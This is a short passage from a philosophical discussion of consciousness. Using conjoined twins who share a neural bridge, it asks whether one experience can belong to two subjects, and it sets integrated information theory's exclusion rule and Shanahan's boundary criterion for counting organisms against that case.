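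QP2 allows one state to serve two workspaces, because it requires a suitable control system but doesn't require that there be only one. Anyone who thinks that every experience belongs to exactly one subject would have to add that claim. Integrated information theory adds something like it, since under its exclusion rule conscious systems cannot overlap. Without such a rule, the taste could be a single state that guides what two people say and do.

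The twins also make it hard to count bodies. Shanahan identifies an organism by the smallest unbroken boundary that encloses all its parts. A single boundary would enclose both girls, but they have two pairs of eyes, look in different directions and can want different things. If he draws a boundary for each girl, he has to decide which of them the bridge belongs to.
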